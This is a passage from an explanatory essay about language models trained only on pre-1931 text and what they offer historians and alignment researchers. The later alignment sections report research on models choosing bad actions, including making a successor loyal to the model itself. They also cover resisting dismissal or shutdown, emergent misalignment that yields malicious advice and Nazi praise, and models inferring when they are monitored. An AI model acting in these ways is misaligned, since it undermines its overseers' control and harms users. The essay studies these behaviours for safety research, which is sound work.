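| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on old books | 36.2% | 14.9% | 34.4% |
| talkie's modern twin | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6% | 9.5% | 37.0% |

Talkie's base model did best in every column. Guessing would be right about one time in five, since most questions have three to seven wrong answers. The modern models can do worse than guessing on long answers because they assign a higher probability to wrong answers written in modern English than to real answers written in old prose.

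This makes talkie's lead over its twin on cloze questions less impressive. Fine-tuning Qwen, a small modern model, on just 119 old books raised its cloze score from 8.6% to 36.2%, nearly as high as talkie's. Talkie still led the fine-tuned model by about ten points in the other two columns, which is better evidence that training from scratch helps. However, talkie's score of 24.9% on constrained generation is not far above chance.

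Underwood and colleagues give most weight to the Brier score, which also penalises misplaced confidence. It is the average squared difference between the probability a model gives an answer and the correct value, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Talkie's base model scored 0.157 and its twin 0.163. If the score averages over the answer options, a model that simply gave five options equal probability would get 0.160:

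(0.8² + 4 × 0.2²) ÷ 5 = 0.160

By this measure, talkie ranks first, but it does barely better than treating every answer as equally likely. Underwood and colleagues conclude that no model they tested is yet reliable enough for the conduct-book experiment, and these results support that conclusion.

#### Writing an answer

In free generation, a model writes its own answer and a Claude model judges it. For 520 of the simpler questions, the judge compares the answer with a real one, without knowing which is which, and passes it if it is at least as good. The other 346 questions, including all the generation tasks, have too many shades of grey for this. The judge instead compares the new answer with each real and wrong answer in turn, and a formula called the Bradley–Terry model turns the results into a strength, θ, for each answer:

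*P*(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

One question was how a US Army engineer in 1861 would have judged whether rifled guns were going to replace smooth-bores in coastal forts. GPT-4o's answer was that both kinds would coexist "until rifled technology matures further". Its strength was −1.65, compared with 1.40 for the weaker of two passages by the real engineer, so the formula gives it about a 5% chance of beating that passage. The answer scored 16 out of 100, on a scale that the team set so that real passages average 90. It probably scored low because of hindsight, since it was too confident that rifled guns would eventually replace smooth-bores.

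| Model | Cloze | Generation | Knowledge, inference and abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930, base | 1.5 | 12.6 | 20.3 |
| talkie-1930, chat | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

Recent commercial models easily beat talkie here. Talkie's chat version did score higher than GPT-4o on generation, but the team treats only gaps of 11 points or more as statistically significant.

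The team also had six people compare pairs of answers. They agreed with each other on 67% of the pairs and with the automated judge's ranking on 69%, so the judge seems about as reliable as a human reader. Every ten points of lead raises the chance that a person prefers the leading model's answer by about five percentage points. By that rule, readers would choose GPT-5.6's answer over talkie's about 69% of the time.

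#### Why the results differ

Talkie's base model chose the right answer to 39.5% of cloze questions but scored only 1.5 out of 100 when it had to write the answers. Choosing requires only giving the real wording a higher probability than the alternatives, and training on old books helps with that. To write an answer, a model has to follow a complicated instruction, work out what the passage needs and compose it. Commercial models have had far more training for this, and they can reason before they answer. Still, they are better at recognizing real answers than at writing their own. When Underwood and colleagues showed reasoning models their own weak answers next to real ones, the models picked the real ones 71% to 84% of the time.

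Of the models tested, talkie was the best at measuring the probability of a sentence and among the worst at conversation. Nobody knows whether GPT-6 Astra would also beat it on likelihood scoring, because closed models don't provide suitable probabilities. One plausible answer may be enough for a history class, but a researcher who wants to know how common an opinion was in print needs the probabilities, and one good answer is weak evidence of those.

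In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, three of the same researchers tentatively concluded that simulating historical perspectives reliably might require pretraining on period prose. Given the new results, they now think the first plausible historical chatbots may come from models that are also trained on later history and can reason about it. That seems right for chatbots, but a forecasting study still needs a model whose training data stops before the events it is asked to predict.

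### A model of texts or of minds?

Poibeau (2026) argues in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* that these models represent surviving archives, shaped by literacy, genre and preservation, and do not simulate past minds or populations. He separates textual, discursive and population-level claims. In the chaperon example, "Etiquette books of 1905 disapproved of unchaperoned outings" is a textual claim. "Educated Americans discussed courtship in terms of reputation" is a discursive claim, about a wider discourse, and "Most American parents disapproved" is a population-level claim.

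A model's answers can support claims about texts and discourse, but population-level claims need other evidence. Historians who learn about past minds from letters usually know who wrote them, to whom and why, so they can allow for a son's wish to reassure his mother. A model's answer has no author whose motives they could consider.

A good benchmark score doesn't solve this. Devereaux (2026), in *Success Without Measure*, warns that the methods that make old texts scoreable also limit the evidence for judging the scores. Chronologic, for example, compares a model's answers with published writing, so a perfect score would show that the model closely matches published writing. Underwood and colleagues acknowledge that a model of random people on the street in 1850 would need a very different benchmark.

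Early opinion polls offer a partial check on these models. Gallup began polling in 1935, and two of the Ranke-4B models have later cutoffs, 1939 and 1946. Researchers could ask those two models a hundred poll questions and measure how far the models' percentages differ from the published results. They would first have to remove newspaper reports of the polls from the training text, or the models might repeat them. If the errors were small and consistent, researchers would have some reason to trust the 1929 model, but less reason to trust the 1913 one, because the relation between print and public opinion may have changed.

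#### Lost disagreement

Training can also hide how much people of one period disagreed. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) found in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* that GPT-3.5 gave almost the same answer every time to some questions on which people differ. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but post-training can still make a model's answers more uniform.

Sampling the base model many times, or naming different writers in the prompt, should recover some of the variety. But the spread of answers reflects the mix of training texts, so 10,000 answers are not equivalent to a survey of 10,000 people. The margin of error would be about one percentage point, but it would apply only to the model's own average, which could be 30 points away from public opinion in 1900.

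Historians could test whether a model has lost the disagreements among people of its period by choosing a subject they already know well. For example, they could ask it to write about the treatment of American Indians in the 1860s, first as a Quaker periodical and then as an army officer, and check whether the answers differ as much as the real documents do.

#### Invented facts, and the archive itself

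Vintage models also invent facts and give no sources for them, so their answers are best used only as leads. A program could search the training corpus for passages that resemble an answer and show them with their authors and dates. Researchers would then treat the passages, not the answer, as evidence. This works only if the corpus is public, as TypewriterLM's is.

But a historian who has the corpus could use a modern model to analyse it directly. Göttlich and colleagues describe several projects that do this. Cummins and Noble use language models to extract religious language and economic information from British wills of 1300 to 1850, in order to separate sincere from nominal religious feeling. Chen, Duffy and Weigand trace the meanings of "race" in British scientific writing. Matthews, Dubreuil and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling language change*, follow the French word *indigène*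 ("indigenous") from 1825 to 1950 by breaking a model's internal representation of each use of the word into separate, interpretable features. The results of all these projects come from real documents, which a sceptic can read.

For most research questions, this seems to me a decisive objection to interviewing a vintage model.

 A modern model may read old texts with modern assumptions, but a historian can catch this by checking its classifications against the passages.

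Vintage models are more useful when no document could contain the answer. The chaperon test compares two versions of a sentence that nobody wrote in 1905. A forecasting test estimates how likely a war looked from the evidence available in 1911, without the hindsight that affects later memoirs. The table lists what a historian could reasonably infer from repeated tests and what would still need documents.

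| Inference from a vintage model | Claim that needs documents |
|---|---|
| A phrase fits the printed English of the period | A particular person used it |
| Writers tended to connect two ideas | How many people connected them, and who they were |
| Novels and etiquette books treat a custom differently | What families did |
| The training text gave little sign of an event | People at the time were surprised by it |
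| The language of the period could express an argument | Somebody made that argument |

In one experiment, talking to talkie lowered people's opinion of the past. The experiment measured the attitudes of living people, so it fits neither category.

### Who should have access?

Anyone can download talkie's weights, which come with a warning, while Ranke-4B's makers, according to daily.dev, plan a "responsible access framework".

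Controlled access has some advantages. The makers could require users to read an explanation of what the model represents, and could refuse people who only want racist quotations to post without context. Misuse is a greater concern for Ranke-4B than for talkie because Ranke-4B's later cutoffs cover the Nazi period, and a model trained on text from those years might write convincing propaganda.

The disadvantage of controlled access is that the people who make claims about a model also decide who may test those claims. They might turn away a hostile critic whose questions are most worth asking. Controlling access would also prevent little misuse while talkie and TypewriterLM are free to download and can produce much of the same prejudice.

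Open weights have already helped research. Since talkie's release in April 2026, at least three outside teams have tested it on historical recall, moral judgements and fit to the period. They found weaknesses that its makers had not reported, and other researchers can repeat their tests on the same files. But nobody can withdraw a model after release, and screenshots of its output don't include the warning on the download page.

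On balance, open weights are better for models meant for research, provided the public chat page explains whose writing the answers draw on. If Ranke-4B's makers are still worried about the later models, they could release the 1913 one first. For the others, they could run a service that accepts any researcher's sentences and returns the probability of each token. Outsiders could then run likelihood tests, including the comparison with Gallup polls, without the weights.

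## What can alignment researchers learn from these models?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act on the goals and values their developers intend, and to find out when they don't. Historians want vintage models for the text they were trained on, but alignment researchers are often more interested in what is missing from the training data. A model with a 1930 cutoff was trained on no programming manuals or reports of safety tests and hardly any stories about artificial minds, so researchers can use it to check which behaviors of modern models depend on that material.

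### Reaching beyond the training text

Developers need to know how a model will behave in situations unlike its training. This is hard to test on modern models because the web is so large that the test questions, or close copies of them, may be in the training text. Levine and colleagues call vintage models "contamination-free by construction". That is a little too strong, since they found leaks in talkie, but leaked text about Roosevelt won't affect a test of whether the model can learn Python.

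Their programming test used HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems. It compared pairs of models of increasing size, with one model in each pair trained on pre-1931 text and the other on the web. Each model was given a few randomly chosen example functions and passed a problem if any of its 100 attempts worked. This scoring is generous, since a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would pass 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Even so, the vintage models did far worse than the web-trained ones, whose training text includes code. The vintage models' scores are rising slowly with scale, but every correct solution they produced was either a single line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to an example.

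Levine and colleagues think the cipher decoder, which talkie wrote by changing a plus sign to a minus, suggests "an understanding of inverse functions". It might, but the encoding function contains only three plus or minus signs. A model that copied the function and flipped one of them at random would be right a third of the time, and would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts. Anyone with talkie's weights could run a more informative test by comparing how probable the minus sign is at that point when talkie is prompted for a decoder and when it is prompted for a second encoder. If talkie has learned something about inverses, the minus sign should be much more probable when it is prompted for a decoder.

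With further training, talkie can do more than write one-line programs. *talkie-1930-coder* is the base model further trained on 100,000 records of AI agents working on software problems. On a variant of SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix bugs in real programs, it solved an average of 20 out of 446 problems (4.5%) over five runs. This shows that a model pretrained on old text can later learn a little of a modern skill. It doesn't show what a model can do with old text alone, because talkie-1930-coder's knowledge of programming came mostly from the new records. Training talkie's web-trained twin on the same records would show how much the old pretraining held it back.

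#### Physics after 1900

mhla has tried a harder test, in which versions of GPT-1900 attempt quantum theory and relativity. The strictest version, described in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, starts from a base model that saw only pre-1900 text. It makes five passes over physics texts from before 1900, learns to converse, and then goes through a stage called "discovery RL". RL stands for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

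mhla's own descriptions give reasons for caution about the other versions. The standard base model includes some data from after 1900, and the physics models built on *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* had extra training on physics texts from as late as 1904. Max Planck proposed in December 1900 that energy comes in fixed amounts, and by 1904 Hendrik Lorentz had published the equations that Einstein's special relativity would reinterpret. If one of these models writes that energy comes in definite quantities, it may simply be repeating Planck.

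Hindsight can also help the model in the strict version. If the person choosing which experiments to describe in the prompt knows the answer, they will naturally pick the few that turned out to matter. In reinforcement learning, a judge who rewards answers that resemble relativity also gives the model information about relativity. GPT-1900 does poorly even on easy school science questions, so if it produces a striking sentence about light or gravity, the sentence is more likely to come from the prompt, the scoring or a leak than from sound reasoning.

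Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed an ambitious test of this kind, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. His "Einstein Test" is to train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would count a system that passed as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

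Much of what Einstein needed for general relativity was in print by 1911, including the geometry of curved spaces and the small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit that the theory later accounted for. But his own papers were in German, and much of the mathematics was in German or French. talkie, TypewriterLM and GPT-1900 were trained almost entirely on English text. If one of them failed the test, its corpus might have lacked the necessary papers, so the failure would be weak evidence about whether language models can make discoveries.

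Work with other models has already answered that broader question. In June 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported that a startup called Physical Superintelligence had used a system running on an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a conjecture about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis's conjecture had been open since 2008. So vintage models are now more interesting for measuring how close a model can get to an insight from a particular body of text. Evans suggests giving the model hints towards the insight. The number of hints it needs would be more informative than a pass or a fail, because it could be used to compare even weak models.

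#### What filtering can keep out

This matters for safety because developers may filter dangerous subjects out of a model's training text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which careful filtering left models deeply ignorant of a chosen technical topic. It also points out that text about how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model infer when someone is watching.

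A vintage model is an extreme case of filtering, since it lacks whole fields of knowledge instead of one. If a capable vintage model could rebuild a missing subject from neighbouring ones, filtering out a dangerous subject would protect less than developers hope. talkie's one-line programs suggest that a model of its size rebuilds very little. But talkie is weak by current standards, and developers most need to know what filtering does to strong models. The trend across sizes is therefore more useful than talkie's own score, and Levine and colleagues found that scores rose with model size.

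### What a vintage model takes itself to be

Modern chat models usually answer that they are AIs when asked what they are. talkie was trained on almost no text about AI systems, and *ArisC's Shortform* reports that it describes itself as a man and claims to remember his childhood. This is one informal report, but it fits the 70 self-descriptions Breen collected, most of which were of men with ordinary professions.

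In *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most*, Landymore quotes David Duvenaud, one of talkie's makers, as saying that the model is "basically" unaware that its training text stops in 1930. He attributes this to its lack of a system prompt, the standing instructions that tell most chat models what they are. He also thinks such models are "not smart enough yet" to work out their own cutoff by introspection.

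talkie describes childhood memories, and ArisC wonders what this implies for the debate about whether AI systems are conscious. Mainly, it shows that such statements are weak evidence. Šekrst (2026) argues in *Who Put the I in AI?* that a model's statement about its inner states is evidence for them only if the statement is about the model itself and depends on the state it describes. talkie's memories meet neither condition, since talkie had no childhood and the details presumably come from memoirs and novels. Šekrst applies the same standard to denials, so a model's statement that it isn't conscious is no evidence either way if post-training taught the model to say it.

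Šekrst also traced where such statements come from, using Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of open models whose developers released copies from many stages of training. The usual denial of consciousness is almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the example conversations used in post-training. Post-training used only about 0.6 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion in pretraining, but it made first-person AI language the default.

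The new identity was shallow, though. The finished model described a typical human day when asked to write a diary, and it produced recognisably AI content in 12 of 25 entries when asked to write one as a fictional AI. Without the formatting that marks whose turn it is to speak, it mostly behaved like the base model. The models in this study have at most 1.4 billion parameters, so a large commercial assistant may keep its AI identity much more consistently.

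These results suggest that talkie's claim to be a man has less to do with its old training text than one would think. Most web pages are also by people writing about human lives. Modern assistants call themselves AIs mostly because of a stage of training that talkie never had. Given talkie's post-training, its web-trained twin might well describe a human childhood too.

talkie's identity is also easy to disturb. Breen, in *Who does Talkie say it is?*, records its replies to "Who are you?" when he turns single neurons up or down. A neuron here is one of 13,696 values that the model computes in the main part of each of its 40 layers, which makes nearly 550,000 in total. With one of them changed, talkie has claimed to be an Egyptian sin-cleanser, a water-hen and Rebellion personified.

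These replies are not typical, because Breen was looking for strange ones. In one search, he tried 5,984 further changes to single neurons and 813 to pairs of neurons, and the AI system Codex picked out 42 results for being surprising, specific and readable. The collection shows the range of identities but not how common each one is. Breen based the collection on a similar library for Qwen, a modern model. Comparing random samples from both models would show whether talkie's identity is unusually unstable.

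### Do the faults blamed on stories about AI still appear?

The web contains a lot of fiction and safety research in which AI systems lie, seize power or resist being switched off. Some researchers suspect that modern models misbehave partly because they learned from this text how an AI is expected to behave. Tice and colleagues call this "self-fulfilling misalignment" and ran the first controlled test of it. They pretrained four models of 6.9 billion parameters each, which differed only in the text about AI in their training data.

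One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the team used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI and of hostile fictional machines such as HAL 9000, which cut about 9% of the pretraining data. The remaining two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total and showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other.

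The team then gave each model 4,174 scenarios and told it that it was an AI assistant. In every scenario, the model chose between a good action and a tempting bad one, such as making its successor loyal to itself instead of to its developers. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios drawn from articles, but not those drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad action.

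| Text about AI in pretraining | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text had only a weak preference for the good action. The extra stories about bad AI merely removed that preference. The improvements from good examples are more impressive. They appeared even on the textbook scenarios, so the model hadn't just memorised the right answers.

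Some of the difference survived identical post-training. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the bad action 34% of the time and the model with good examples 9%. But the model with extra bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one, which a simple theory of self-fulfilling stories wouldn't predict. The team suggests that models may be easier to train out of bad behaviour if they have seen plenty of it. The team did only one pretraining run for each model, so chance may also have played a part.

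The filtered model still chose the bad action in 31% of the article scenarios. About two thirds of the ordinary model's bad choices therefore don't seem to depend on stories about AI, although the filter must have missed some of those stories. A vintage model could help explain the bad choices that remain after filtering. TypewriterLM's 1913 cutoff excludes Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, a 1920 play in which artificial workers rise up and kill nearly everyone. talkie's corpus may include the play in English translation, and both models could have learned from *Frankenstein*.

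#### A test without the word "AI"

Scenarios that threaten a model with being switched off would need rewriting, because a model that answers as though it were a man will respond to the threat as one of murder, if it responds coherently at all. A researcher could instead write about a steward who learns that his employer means to dismiss him. The steward could hand over the accounts honestly, or alter them so that the household can't manage without him. A second version would replace the steward with "a thinking machine that keeps the accounts".

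The researcher would give both versions to talkie and its web-trained twin. Suppose each model alters the accounts 30% of the time when it plays the steward. If the twin's rate rises to 45% when it plays the machine and talkie's stays at 30%, modern stories about AI are a likely cause. If both models reach 45%, the cause must be something that old text also contains, such as stories about disobedient servants and monsters. The test should also include choices with an obvious answer, because a model that can't follow the scenario will choose at random and look badly behaved half the time.

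#### Emergent misalignment

Vintage models could also help explain emergent misalignment, the general bad behaviour that can follow training on narrow harmful material. In the original experiment, which Evans described to 80,000 Hours, his team trained GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious advice and praised the Nazis in answers unrelated to code. Training on secure code had no such effect, and the misalignment mostly went away if the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code, say for a computer security class. OpenAI found that training a model to give wrong answers in any one of many narrow subjects also caused the effect, but training on correct answers did not.

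Evans's tentative explanation is based on the characters in the pretraining text. Hardly anyone has written about an assistant that is kind and honest about everything except Python. A generally malicious character is much more familiar, so the training shifts the model towards that. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this inside four open models. Harmful training strengthened internal features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Turning up a single feature in a well-behaved model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned.

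If any familiar villain is enough to produce the effect, talkie should show it too, since its training text includes plenty of swindlers and poisoners. If the effect depends on internet trolls and evil computers, talkie should show less of it than its twin. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published this experiment or any other systematic test of misaligned behaviour in a vintage model.

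The bad advice in the examples has to be something people in 1930 would have recognised as bad. Telling a reader to leave the gas tap open overnight would work, but some medical advice that sounds criminal today appeared in respectable household manuals. The measure of general misbehaviour also has to suit the period. A modern judge would mark talkie's ordinary opinions on race as misaligned before any harmful training began, so it would be better to count lies, threats and encouragement to crime.

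The form of the examples also matters. Vetter and colleagues found that human-written documents with relevant content didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, while model-generated question-and-answer pairs based on the same content did. If modern phrasing is part of the cause, a modern model's examples could cause emergent misalignment in talkie through their phrasing. The researchers could avoid this by writing the answers using only words from an old source passage, as Luo and colleagues did for TypewriterLM.

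A negative result would be hard to interpret, because Evans's team saw much less emergent misalignment from insecure code in weaker models. He thinks a model may need to understand why the behaviour is bad before it generalises from it. If the twin became generally malicious after the same training and talkie did not, talkie's small size couldn't be the reason. Affected models often misbehave in only some of their answers, so the samples would have to be large. Telling a model that misbehaves in 5% of its answers from one that does so in 1% would take about 280 answers from each.

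### ProgressGym and nine centuries of values

Most alignment methods train a model on the preferences of people living now. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worry that this could cause value lock-in, in which AI systems learn a society's current moral mistakes and reinforce them in millions of users. They propose "progress alignment", in which AI systems would learn from how moral views changed in the past. Their *ProgressGym* provides data, models and tests for this.

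The team collected 38 gigabytes of text dated from 1221 to 2022, nearly all of it in English. They further trained two modern models, the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, separately on text from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, producing 18 models. To teach these models to answer questions, the team used GPT-4 to select example conversations that seemed timeless and morally neutral.

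The team measured each model's expressed values with 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas, moral priorities and general outlook on the world, then reduced the results to 19 numbers per model. One number might measure how often the model puts a particular moral rule ahead of the others, and another how strongly it leans towards a certain worldview. They compared models by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are in exactly the same proportions and 0 when they are unrelated.

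The century models stand in for the people of their time, and an AI system that is being aligned meets them in order. In the first task, PG-Follow, the system should match each century's values as they change:

PG-Follow score = sum over all centuries of cosine(values of the century's model, values of the AI system at that time)

With nine centuries, the score can't exceed 9. PG-Predict gives more credit for matching later centuries, so the AI system has to anticipate how values will change. In PG-Coevolve, the influence runs both ways, because the team also uses the AI system's output to train the model that represents people. The team then checks whether that model's values still develop as they did in history or get stuck.

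The simplest method realigns the AI system to each new century. The alternatives extrapolate, so if approval of an answer rose from 40% to 55% between two centuries, they would train the system towards a figure above 55%. The table shows scores with direct preference optimisation, which was also used to train talkie. Where the paper lists two variants of a method, the table gives scores for the one that builds on the previous century's system.

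| Method | PG-Follow | PG-Predict | PG-Coevolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realign to each century | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
| Extrapolate one century ahead | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| Extrapolate two centuries ahead | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

Extrapolation did slightly worse than simple realignment at prediction, the task it was designed for. It helped only in PG-Coevolve, when extrapolating two centuries ahead. With another training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, extrapolation got the best prediction score, so the ranking depends on the training method. Qiu and colleagues call the results "merely exploratory and far from conclusive".

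A more basic problem is that the century models may not have the values of their centuries. They are fine-tuned modern models, so the "thirteenth-century" one had already learned from the web about the abolition of slavery. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models seem limited in how well they reflect historical trends in values. If so, a high score for following the models doesn't show success at following real historical changes in values.

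Vintage models would be better stand-ins, but only for recent centuries. The *ProgressGym* corpus includes 60,221 early English books averaging about 116,000 characters each. At four characters per token, that is about 1.7 billion tokens, enough for a model with fewer than 100 million parameters by the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. A series of models with cutoffs 20 or 30 years apart, starting around 1850, would be more realistic. Each model should train mainly on text from its own interval, so that older text doesn't hide changes in values.

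### From the model of 1930 to today's models

Vintage models make an old worry about moral blind spots more concrete. It can be put as an argument:

1. A model aligned with the values of 1930 would express views that most people now reject.
2. The text and the human preferences that shape today's models also belong to a particular time.
3. So today's models probably express some views that most people will later reject.

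talkie's opinions on spanking and interracial marriage support the claim about 1930, although Claude rated its answers and people in 1930 did not. One objection is that the text of 1930 included reformers. It did, but raters from 1930 would mostly have preferred answers that agreed with their own views, so the reformers' views would rarely have become the model's default.

Reformers would also have been an unreliable guide. In 1930 many educated people who thought of themselves as progressive supported eugenics. The number of American states with compulsory sterilisation laws had grown from one in 1907 to more than two dozen by the early 1930s. A system that extrapolated from that trend would have favoured more sterilisation. We can now easily pick out the reformers who turned out to be right, but nobody could have given a training program that list in 1930.

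Another objection is that post-training can override the text. To a large extent it can, as Šekrst's results on self-description show, although Tice and colleagues found that some effects of pretraining survive. But this doesn't weaken the argument much, because the people who write and rate the post-training examples are also alive today, and they can only remove the prejudices they recognise, not those they share and haven't noticed. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* predicts that developers will have little trouble changing specific, easily noticed behaviours from one model to the next, but may have a lot of trouble changing abstract attitudes. Unrecognised moral errors are more likely to be abstract attitudes.

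Today's text records nearly a century more of moral change and argument than the text of 1930 did, so a modern model can discuss its own possible blind spots at length. This should help a little, but knowing that moral views change isn't enough to identify which ones will. Readers in 1930 also knew that their grandparents had argued about slavery, and most of them still didn't ask which of their own customs would look as bad.

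The conclusion is plausible but quite weak. Suppose a model expresses 100 moral views with confidence, and each has an independent 2% chance of losing majority support over the next century. The chance that at least one will lose it is 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), even though each view is 98% likely to keep it. The argument therefore gives developers a reason to expect some mistakes, but almost no reason to distrust any particular opinion, such as that torture is wrong.

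#### Rejected or wrong?

Later generations sometimes reject a view because circumstances have changed, not because it was wrong. Jobs were scarce in the 1930s, for example, and some of the Americans who told Gallup that wives shouldn't take paid work may have been thinking about how to share out the work. If so, later prosperity would have changed their answer without correcting any moral principle.

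Opinion can also get worse. German newspapers expressed very different values in 1938 than in 1928. Nobody should want a model from 1928 to have anticipated that change, but PG-Predict would reward it for doing so. Although Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress, giving extra credit for resembling later people implies that later values are better. That may be roughly right over nine centuries, at least on slavery and cruel punishments, but it can be disastrously wrong over a single decade.

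So researchers need some sign of error that doesn't depend on knowing what happened next. One possible sign is inconsistency. An alignment researcher in 1930 could have noticed that talkie's support for equality in the abstract conflicts with its verdicts on particular groups. Another is that a view rests on factual claims for which writers of the time had poor evidence, such as many claims about inherited character.

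Researchers can use vintage models to test whether such signs are any good. Evans points out that history can supply correct answers for training and testing AI systems when human raters can't judge the output. He is thinking of forecasts and inventions, but researchers could also test methods for finding blind spots. They would give a method 300 of talkie's moral views and have it flag those that look most suspect, using only text from before 1931. Suppose it flagged 50 views, and 20 of those later lost majority support, compared with 25 of the other 250. The flagged views would have lost support four times as often (40% against 10%), which would be a good reason to try the method on a modern model.

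The main danger is that researchers would design the method to catch the cases they already know about. They could guard against this by developing it on talkie, settling every detail, and then running it once on a model trained on text from another language and period, such as Kocur's Polish model. They would also have to read the overturned views and use their own moral judgement to decide which changes were improvements.

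The test is worth running soon because AI systems may already be slowing moral change. Qiu and colleagues cite a study in which people who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model shifted their views towards the model's. Forethought adds that text by or about today's models is likely to influence later ones through their training data. The writers who held the opinions of 1930 grew old and younger writers replaced them, but a model's answers from 2026 could continue to be used to train later models.
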